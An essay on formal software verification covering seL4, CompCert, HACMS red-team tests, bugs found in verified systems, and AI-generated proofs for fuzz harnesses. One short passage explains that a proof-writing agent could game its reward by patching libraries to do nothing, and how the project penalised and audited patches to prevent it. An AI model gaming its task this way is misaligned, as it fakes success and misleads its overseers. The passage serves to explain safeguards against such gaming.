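Real hardware can depart from the model. On one development board, the team often saw interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) that the kernel had switched off and the model therefore ruled out. The proof implied that any code for handling them could never run and could safely be deleted. As with the absolute-value function on a 32-bit processor, the proof was valid but one of its premises was false. Engineers can add the faulty behaviour to the model and prove that the kernel handles it.

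### The price of seL4

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It covers about 7,500 lines of C, so each line of code required about 27 lines of proof. On average, each person verified between one and two lines of C per working day.

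Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 6 person-years of proof. In 2014 they put the cost of seL4, including its development, at $362 per line. The industry's rule of thumb is about $1,000 per line to certify software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. Even the highest level doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code. The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, a figure still sometimes repeated, but the team later called this "an embarrassing typo".

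The work also uncovered many mistakes. Relating the two specifications led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which fixed bugs. Verifying the C code then exposed 144 more defects. Earlier use of the kernel, in some student projects and an effort to move it to another processor, had exposed only 16, but this was not a serious test campaign and isn't a fair measure of testing. Many of the 144 were simple slips. On the ARM processor, for instance, the value 255 means that no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for 0 instead. Many of these slips could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

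When a programmer changes verified code, somebody has to repair the proof, and the effort depends less on the length of the change than on how many invariants it disturbs. The team designed and wrote one new system call in a day and adjusted the proof in under a week. Another change, which added a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages, affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The team still kept the proof up to date as the kernel developed, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

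### CompCert and what it means to preserve a program

A bug in a compiler can turn a verified program into a faulty binary. seL4's developers addressed this by checking the compiler's output for one program. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a more general solution, the CompCert compiler, which is proved correct for every program it accepts. It translates a large subset of C into machine instructions, at first for the PowerPC processor, which is common in aircraft.

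To state the theorem, Leroy first had to define what a program does. A program's behaviour, in this definition, consists of whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", together with everything it exchanges with the outside world along the way. Going wrong means doing something that has no defined result, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem is then:

```
if CompCert turns source program S into compiled program C,
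and S has behaviour B, and B is not "going wrong",
then C has behaviour B
```

This is called semantic preservation. It gives no guarantee for a source program with undefined behaviour, since such a program has no correct behaviour to preserve. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs, and Leroy pointed out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

Semantic preservation also applies to mistakes. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a signed number overflows, but CompCert's definition of the language does. The absolute-value function therefore has a defined behaviour on −2,147,483,648, which is to return the wrong answer, and the compiled version will return the same wrong answer.

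Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq, since renamed Rocq. The development came to 42,000 lines and took about 3 person-years. The compiler made up 14 per cent of the lines, definitions of the languages 10 per cent and the proof 76 per cent, so there were between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler. This ratio is much lower than seL4's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because code written in Coq's own language is easier to reason about than C.

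CompCert's structure also reduced the work of proving it correct. It works in 14 passes, each making a limited change to the program, so Leroy could prove each pass separately and join the results. For some steps, he avoided proving the algorithm at all. For example, CompCert must assign a program's temporary values to the processor's few registers, and two values that are needed at the same time can't share one. The algorithm for finding a good assignment is complicated, but the result is easy to check, so CompCert uses unverified code to find the assignment and a small verified program to check that no conflicting values share a register. If the check fails, CompCert stops.

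In 2009 CompCert's trusted base still included the definitions of C and of the PowerPC instructions, the parser that reads the source file, the assembler and linker that produce the final binary, and Coq and the tools that turn Coq code into a running program. Leroy thought the definitions were the most delicate part because, like any specification, they have to match what people have in mind. On a small set of benchmarks, code compiled by CompCert ran 12 per cent slower than code compiled by GCC at GCC's usual optimisation setting. By 2018 CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines and taken 6 person-years of work, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

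### HACMS: verified parts in a helicopter under attack

A vehicle contains far more software than a kernel, too much to verify entirely by hand. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out how much security a few verified parts could add. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's design. Professional penetration testers, the "red team", first spent six weeks attacking the existing vehicles, with full access to the documentation and source code. They found serious weaknesses in every one. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

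Researchers then spent 16 months rebuilding the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of it in a new language designed to rule out memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array, which attackers often exploit. The new software had about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. The researchers proved that it was free of memory errors, that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. This last guarantee did not cover jamming, which can keep messages from arriving. The red team got another six weeks with the source code and design documents and could not break in, though only wireless attacks counted.

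This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had almost no security, so a competent programmer who added ordinary authentication, with no proofs, might also have stopped the first attack. The programme had no comparison vehicle rebuilt with equal care but without formal methods. Six weeks without a successful attack is still a test result, even if the testers were skilled and knew the system well.

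The later work on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, depended more directly on a theorem. In 2013 the red team had compromised the helicopter so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) explains the new design using the quadcopter's mission computer, which had a similar architecture. Untrusted software, such as the camera's, runs inside a copy of Linux. Linux can communicate with the rest of the system only through a component that handles encryption, which is also the only route to the computer that flies the aircraft. An attacker who takes over Linux therefore controls the camera but cannot send commands to the flight computer. This protection depends on the separation between components, which seL4's integrity theorem guarantees.

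In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. During the flight it was attacked by rogue camera software and by a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. According to AcaWiki, a site that summarises research papers, the attackers already had root access (full administrator rights) within the system. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft kept operating safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

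Most of the software on board remained unverified, including Linux and the camera software. The argument for the design also holds only if the encryption component works correctly and nobody can guess the keys. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the tools could not yet prove the security of the whole system. But Boeing's engineers, who weren't verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding themselves, so a team can benefit from an expensive proof without being able to write one.

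### Use in industry

A few industries now use verified software routinely, mostly in small components that many products share. Firefox has included cryptographic code from HACL*, a verified library, since 2017, and Chrome's cryptographic library also contains verified arithmetic. Amazon has used model checking to look for rare errors in the designs of its cloud services. Makers of flight software have long relied on static analysis, in which a tool examines the source code without running it. In 2003 one such tool, Astrée, automatically proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that its compiler had been qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could count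 the use of a compiler as part of the evidence that regulators require.

### What made these systems tractable

The main cases differ in what was proved as well as in how much code was involved:

| System | Size | Property | Effort | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | The code does only what the abstract specification permits | About 20 person-years | Compiler, assembly code, start-up code, hardware |
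| CompCert, 2009 | About 5,900 lines of Coq | Compiled programs behave like their source | About 3 person-years | Definitions of C and PowerPC, parser, assembler, linker |
| HACMS quadcopter, first phase | About 80,000 lines | No memory errors; correct handling of valid and invalid messages | 16 months, several organisations | Hardware; no physical access |

The quadcopter and A340 software are much larger than seL4 or CompCert, but the proofs about them cover much less. Flight software that never divides by zero, for example, can still steer an aircraft into a hill. seL4 and CompCert were proven to do everything their specifications require, but each proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

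Small size matters partly because the work needed for a proof can grow faster than the program. Every operation in a kernel must preserve every invariant, so doubling both the operations and the invariants quadruples the number of combinations to prove, though many are trivial. CompCert largely avoids this because its passes are separate, so someone who adds a pass needs to prove only that pass.

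Both teams also had a fairly clear idea of what their program was supposed to do. C has a written standard, and seL4 belongs to a family of kernels with a long history. The seL4 team needed only about four person-months to write the kernel's abstract specification.

The developers also designed seL4 to be easy to verify. It keeps interrupts off most of the time and checks for them at a few chosen points, so the proof doesn't have to cover an interruption after every instruction. The programmers gave up several common features of C. The verified version runs on a single processor core, because proofs about code running on several cores at once are much harder. According to Klein and colleagues, these constraints often improved the design.

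Ordinary software usually has none of these advantages. Verifying 30 million lines of code, somewhat less than the current Linux kernel, would take about 80,000 person-years at seL4's rate, or 24,000 at the rate the team expected for a second kernel. Both figures assume that effort grows only in proportion to size. AI systems have greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs since 2025, but a payroll system or a web browser would still need a specification, and its requirements might change every month.

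The published successes also give a misleading picture of how often such projects work. Researchers mostly chose programs they thought they could verify, often wrote those programs themselves, and were among the best in the world at this kind of proof. Failed attempts attract less attention. One team set out to verify Hyper-V, the Microsoft product that runs several operating systems on one machine, but gave up on the full proof and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealised version instead. Nobody has counted how many other attempts ended that way, so a company can't use the published record to estimate its chances of verifying the software it already has.

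## Bugs found in verified software

Since about 2010, outsiders have looked for bugs in verified systems such as CompCert by feeding them strange inputs or reading the parts that the proofs don't cover. They have found many bugs, most of them in unverified code next to the verified part. The rest were in specifications, descriptions of the machine, and occasionally a proof.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

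Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Because nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, the team compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If two compilers agreed and a third didn't, the third was probably wrong. This works only if every test program has a single correct meaning, so much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code is there to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour listed in the C standard.

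All eleven compilers crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux, for example, turned a comparison of 1 with 255 into code that reported 1 as the larger number. The team reported 325 bugs:

| Compiler | Bugs reported |
|---|---|
| LLVM | 202 |
| GCC | 79 |
| The other nine, including CompCert | 44 |

These numbers depend heavily on which compilers the team searched most. LLVM's developers usually fixed a bug within a week, which made it worth looking for the next one. The team mostly stopped looking for bugs in the five commercial compilers after finding a few of each kind.

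CompCert had six wrong-code bugs in its then-unverified front end, which reads the C source. One made a program evaluate −1 > 1 as true because CompCert had treated a signed comparison as unsigned. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit offset, which can't go below −32,768. The model left out this limit, and CompCert produced an offset of −44,432 without contradicting its theorem. The unverified assembler caught the error. There were also a handful of crashes.

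Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. The team then ran Csmith against the new version for about six CPU-years and found no case where it generated wrong code. Most optimisation happens in a compiler's middle stages, and Csmith found bugs there in every compiler tested except CompCert, which is consistent with CompCert's theorem. But Csmith's test programs did not include floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the result covers only part of the language.

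### Three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when machines crash and the network loses messages. Protocols for this are hard to get right. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read the code and tested it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail.

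"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in verification tools. More than eight months of looking for mistakes in the protocols themselves turned up none.

Most of the shim bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's code assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when it arrived in two. A client could also add extra commands to a request by including a line break. When Verdi saved a new snapshot of its data, it erased the old one first, so a crash before the new one was saved lost both. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers communicated by UDP, which can drop or repeat packets. A repeated packet could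 overwrite a new value with an old one.

One bug is harder to classify because it occurred in verified code, though Fonseca and colleagues count it as a shim bug. Verdi's proof covered a function that lists the entries a slow server has missed. The function calls itself once for each entry, so when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not rule out this crash because it assumed unlimited memory.

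Most of these bugs came from only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for this code and for the specifications and tools, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Specifications that left something out

A network can deliver the same request twice, which matters if the request is to transfer money. IronFleet's server discards duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to switch the feature off, and the verifier still accepted it. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include handling each request exactly once. A programmer building on IronFleet might well have assumed that the proof covered this.

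The best-known case of this kind affected nearly every Wi-Fi device. When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford published a proof, written by hand, that this exchange keeps the key secret and that both sides end up with the same key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how to break the encryption anyway:

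1. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, and starts numbering its packets.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and starts numbering from the beginning.
4. Two different packets now go out under the same key and the same number. Anyone who knows or can guess the contents of one can work out the contents of the other.

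The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, because the key stays secret and both sides have the same one. The proof did not model when a device installs the key, and nobody had thought to require that the device install it only once.

### The machine underneath

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. Jon Bentley used it in *Programming Pearls* (1986) to teach programmers how to prove code correct. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch reported that Bentley's program and the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library shared a bug. Both calculated the middle position as (low + high) / 2. In a list of more than about a billion entries, low + high can exceed the largest signed 32-bit integer. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,400,000,000, the sum wraps round to a negative number and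 the calculated middle is position −847,483,648. The fix is to calculate low + (high − low) / 2. The Java version had been in use for about nine years before the bug broke somebody's program. Bentley's proof, like the one for the absolute value, was about integers of unlimited size.

Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits behavior that models of processors usually leave out. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and continues before the condition has been evaluated. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small fast memory. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside an array before reading it. An attacker can get the processor to predict that the check will succeed, read a secret beyond the end of the array, and use the secret to select what to fetch next. By timing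 later reads, the attacker can find out what was fetched and so infer the secret. A proof that the program never reads outside the array still holds for the model, because the model doesn't include reads made on a wrong prediction.

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, writes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (2026) that the official description of a processor's instructions deliberately leaves out how long they take, so a proof based on it can't rule out leaks through timing. Such a proof also can't rule out physical faults, such as those caused by Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

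Compilers can introduce timing leaks too. Cryptographers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, but an optimising compiler may turn it into code whose running time depends on the key. Muehlhauser notes in an article for MIRI that power consumption and radio emissions can also reveal keys.

seL4 has had faults of this kind itself. The project's release notes for seL4 16.0.0 (2026) describe two that affected verified versions of the kernel. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with sufficient rights could crash the kernel by asking it to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use. The project rated this critical, and it affected every earlier release. The other fault let one program's value in a processor register leak into another program. Both faults lay in operations that the proofs assume to be correct. A third fault was more serious, since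 it let an attacker run any code with the kernel's full powers, but it affected only configurations that nobody had verified.

### Errors in proofs

Proofs written by hand are sometimes wrong. Muehlhauser gives the example of a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a proof that it was secure. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof of the relevant theorem was only four pages long, but it contained an error that nobody had noticed.

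Some machine-checked results have also failed. Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, studied a program for zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Its developers had verified it in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. Oechsner and colleagues found that the part of the proof meant to rule out cheating was wrong, and that an attacker could get honest users to accept false statements. The formal definition of "without revealing why" was also too weak, which a proof checker can't detect, so the other party could recover the secret.

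Verification tools can also report success when they haven't proven anything. IronFleet was distributed with a solver that crashed on startup because its libraries were incompatible. The program that read the verifier's output stopped at the line reporting no errors and missed the next line, which reported the crash. It would therefore report success for any program, even one asserting that false is true. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the parts of the verifiers that do the reasoning, but they weren't looking for bugs there.

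### The dispute over libcrux

The largest recent collection of bugs comes from libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from Cryspen (also called CE Labs). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and has quarrelled publicly with Cryspen, so both companies have an interest in how people count the bugs.

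Nine of the thirteen bugs were in unverified code. One mixed up the order in which processors store bytes and caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter wrapped round to zero, so the program would reuse numbers that must never repeat under the same key, as in the Wi-Fi attack.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. The easiest to follow concerns ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens certain numbers to d bits, and later expands each short number y to 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest integer. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. Half the divisor is 2^(d−1) here, but the specification added 1,664, which is correct for shortening. With d = 1, it expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0.

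The running code used the correct formula, so this error harmed no users. But the code did not meet its specification, and a proof that it did should have failed. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) traces the oversight to the build settings, which made the checker accept this module without checking its proof. The checker also accepted, without checking its proof, a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers all fit into one bit, in a module that the documentation listed as fully verified. The firm's account is detailed enough for others to check, but it overstates one point. The firm claims that the wrong formula disagrees with the standard on every input for five values of d, but for d = 11 the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

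The fourth error was in a description of how a multiplication instruction behaves on Intel processors. Symbolic Software (2026) published it along with two places where running code departed from the official standard for digital signatures. Cryspen fixed both by early March. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six of Cryspen's projects. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, confirms several other bugs in three libcrux packages and rates their severity 8.7 out of 10.

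In February, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the company's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He said that libcrux was a young library, that only some of it was verified, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's list doesn't contradict this if "verified code" means the Rust code that runs. But Bhargavan also said that every change had to pass verification again before the company accepted it, which is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's description of the build settings.

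Bhargavan's record of HACL*, the older library that Firefox uses, is more informative because it covers nine years. HACL* consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over the nine years, its developers found two errors in the specifications. Bugs in the unverified C were more common, usually on kinds of machine that the developers hadn't tested. By the developers' own account, the generated lines caused few problems.

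### What the cases say about two old objections

The table gives a rough count of where the bugs were in three of these studies. It leaves out CompCert's crashes and counts Verdi's stack overflow and the Intel instruction as errors in the model of the machine.

| Study | Unverified surroundings | Model of the machine | Specification | Proof or proof tools | Verified code that broke its specification |
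|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert only | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Kobeissi | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The libcrux code that differed from its specification isn't in the last column, because the specification was wrong and nobody had checked the proof.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never make software trustworthy in the way that they make mathematics trustworthy. On their account, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, looked for holes and used the result in their own work, not merely because a proof exists. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull.

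The usual reply is that a machine can check the proof, as Isabelle did for seL4. The zeros in the last column support this. A proof checker also seems more reliable at catching errors in the steps of a proof than colleagues, who missed one in a four-page proof about signatures.

But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were largely right about specifications. People found the gaps in the IronFleet and Wi-Fi results by reading, arguing and attacking, which is close to the social process they described. The false lemma in libcrux lasted almost a year, apparently because no person or machine had checked it. The social process is slower and less reliable than they suggested, though. Many programmers read Bentley's book, but the overflow in its binary search took two decades to become widely known.

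Their second argument was that real programs change constantly, and they saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, quotes their verdict that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification". Donaldson, who moved from verification to random testing because verification wouldn't scale, thinks they anticipated a real problem. Besides the person-year that one change to seL4 required, Donaldson cites Amazon, whose engineers found that small and seemingly unrelated edits could make a solver fail on code it had previously verified. These failures delayed releases on one project. The argument is still about effort, though, and seL4's developers have kept their proof up to date for more than fifteen years.

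Lipton's blog was later more favorable to formal methods. Under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen", *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) repeated the result that Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified parts.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. Fetzer argued that we can learn how a physical process behaves only by observing it.

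A theorem about software is conditional on its model of the machine. Fetzer was right about this, and Hoare had largely granted it in 1969 by listing the machine's behaviour among the conditions for using a program. The practical importance of this limit depends on how often the model is wrong. In the table, errors in the model account for 4 of 37 bugs, and the assembler caught two of those. Spectre, however, affected most modern processors at once. Engineers can add caches, memory limits and guessed branches to a model after an attack has shown that they matter, but they can't prove that nothing else is missing.

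Fetzer's argument also applies to testing, which covers only the machines and conditions that somebody tried. With a conditional theorem, engineers at least know to test its assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues did this and left the verified code alone.

### What bug counts can show

Verification very probably makes the verified parts of software more reliable, but the evidence from these studies is weaker than the zero bug counts make it seem. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, while the verified prototypes had no protocol bugs. They declined to compare the totals because the ordinary systems had far more features and users, and because users had reported the bugs in those systems, whereas the researchers had searched for the prototypes' bugs themselves.

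The same sample suggests a limit on what verifying a protocol can achieve. Only 12 of its 555 bugs, about 2 per cent, were protocol bugs. About 70 per cent were in storage and management tools, most of which the verified prototypes didn't have.

An absence of bugs also depends on how hard people have already looked. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a tester finds reflects the state of the software as much as the tester's skill. For example, LLVM 2.6 generated wrong code for about 0.25 per cent of Csmith's test programs, but version 2.8 did so for only 0.0002 per cent, after LLVM's developers had fixed many of the bugs the Csmith team reported. On this one test, intensive fuzzing and repair had brought LLVM fairly close to a verified compiler without any proof.

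Verification may find few new bugs in software that has already been tested thoroughly. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large effort to verify Rust's standard library found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, only lesser faults such as wrong results from some shift operations and missing safety warnings. A count of bugs found does not include the errors that the proofs rule out.

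It can also be unclear whether a bug was found because of the proof. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes checking a distributed system already in use. The system had been tested extensively, but engineers first noticed many of its bugs while writing the specification, before any tool had checked it. Somebody who read the code as closely for another reason might have noticed them too.

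After the study by Fonseca and colleagues came out, Derek Jones proposed a fairer test on a mailing list for safety engineers. His post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. Few studies record the resources used, but *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) does. It verified separate pieces of four small operating systems for memory safety, using 73 proofs, and found 19 new defects. The median proof took 72 minutes to write and covered 185 lines of C. If the median is close to the average, the proofs took about 88 hours, or between four and five hours per defect. To answer Jones's question, another team would have to spend the same 88 hours testing the same code.

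## Proofs of software written by AI systems

Proofs like seL4's took a great deal of labour, much of which language models can now do. Writing proofs suits them better than most kinds of writing because a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, whereas a reader can easily overlook a mistake in an essay or program that a model wrote.

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. If a model hallucinated a proof, the proof checker would reject it and the model would have to try again. Kleppmann preferred AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand, and expected writing the specification to become the hard part.

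Failed attempts don't weaken a valid proof. If a model produces 999 invalid proofs and then a valid one, the valid one proves as much as if it had come first. Tests are different, because a model that keeps changing a program until it passes a fixed set of tests may end up with a program that passes those tests but fails on most other inputs.

AI systems quickly came to need less human help with proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. By August 2026, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) described CryptoProver, a system that needs much less help. Given a statement of what a library's public functions must do, it writes the specifications of the internal functions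 and all the proofs, without changing the code. It produced a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library whose developers had needed three people and five months for their own proof.

In this arrangement, a poor internal specification written by the AI system does little harm. If the internal specifications are too weak to imply the final theorem, the checker rejects the proof. A person still has to read the statement of the final theorem.

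### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Most open-source libraries have no formal specification, but many have fuzz tests. A fuzz test, also called a harness, is a short program that passes random bytes to a library and checks whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests on many libraries. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had turned such tests into proofs about 123 libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

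A fuzz test already contains a simple specification, that the program shouldn't crash whatever bytes it receives. Fuzzing checks this for a sample of inputs, while Anthropic and Theorem proved it for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method works:

1. A compiler combines the library and the fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a precise public description. It also inserts checks, called sanitizers, that stop the program when it reads outside an array or does something else that C leaves undefined.
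2. A tool combines the binary with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this theorem by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched binary, and the agent proves that instead.

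The sanitizers make the theorem more useful. A C program that reads past the end of an array often keeps running with whatever data is there, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The sanitizers turn most such errors into crashes, which the theorem rules out. They can miss an access that overshoots one array by enough to land inside another.

An agent rewarded only for finished proofs could use patches to remove a library's functionality, because a program that exits as soon as it starts never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

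### Modelling a Linux process

To prove that a program never crashes, one first has to define a crash. *SafeJIT* (2026), which concerns a different verified program, does this with a model that records the processor's registers, the memory with its access permissions, and the state of the operating system, such as which files are open. Each step of the model is either one machine instruction or one request to the operating system. The model has a next step for everything a process can normally do, but none for a crash. "The program never crashes" then means that it never reaches a state from which it can't continue.

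The details of such a model matter, as they did for the absolute-value function. Processors keep copies of recent instructions in a cache. A program that writes new instructions into memory has to flush this cache before running them, or the processor may run the old ones. In the standard RISC-V model, the flush instruction does nothing, so a proof could miss a missing flush. *SafeJIT*'s model tracks which bytes have changed since the last flush, and a program that runs those bytes before flushing again gets stuck.

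The theorem holds for every operating system response and every placement of the program's memory that the Anthropic and Theorem model allows. The model covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code.

### What the project produced

Claude's proofs cover 239 fuzz tests. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the property as a normal exit with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs total 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof has about 27 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes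 several instructions, so the machine-written proofs are longer relative to the code they cover. They also prove less, because most only rule out crashes, while seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does.

The length matters less than it would if a person had to read the proofs, but it does affect the price. Lim and colleagues put the token cost of generating proofs first among the things future work needs to improve, followed by reusing proofs when several libraries share code.

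Claude found hundreds of bugs during this work. Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. One, in the XML library libexpat, could make the program write past the end of a buffer. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because they can test small inputs much faster. A proof attempt, by contrast, has to cover inputs of every size.

Some of the fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and fail if it differs from the original. The theorem then shows that the decompressed result matches the original for every input under the limit. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would pass the same test without compressing anything. OpenNET reports that the project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published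 standard for the format. This result is stronger because functions that returned their input unchanged would not meet the standard.

### The calls a fuzz test never makes

The main objection comes from people who have worked on fuzzing for a decade. A fuzz test usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order with fixed settings, and so the theorem covers only that way of using the library. Lim and colleagues show this with a small library they invented, which opens a file, reads from it and closes it. Its read function works roughly like this:

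```
read n bytes from file f:
    if f.position ≥ f.size then return nothing
    if n > f.size then n := f.size
    copy n bytes, starting at f.position
    f.position := f.position + n
```

The third line should limit n to the number of bytes left, f.size − f.position, but limits it to the size of the whole file. On the first read the position is 0, so the two limits are equal and the function works. Suppose the file has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, then tries to read 40 more. Only 24 are left, but the function copies 40, 16 of them from memory beyond the end of the file.

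The fuzz test for this library opens the file, reads once and closes it. A prover can establish that the test never crashes on any input. But an ordinary program that reads a file in pieces would trigger the bug. The library is invented, so the example can't show how many of the 123 real libraries have such a bug. Still, fuzz tests with one fixed sequence of calls are common enough that some probably do.

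Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness for verification. It reads its input as a sequence of function calls and their arguments, and skips any call that would break the library's rules. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for other people's provers, without finished proofs. The proofs would be harder because the sequence can be any length and each call depends on the state left by earlier calls.

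The new harnesses also need a list of the library's rules, which brings back part of the problem that fuzz tests avoided. AI agents extract the rules from the code and documentation, and the researchers then check the harnesses by hand. If an agent concluded from the read function above that a program may read from a file only once, the harness would never make a second read, and the proof would succeed despite the bug.

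### Signal

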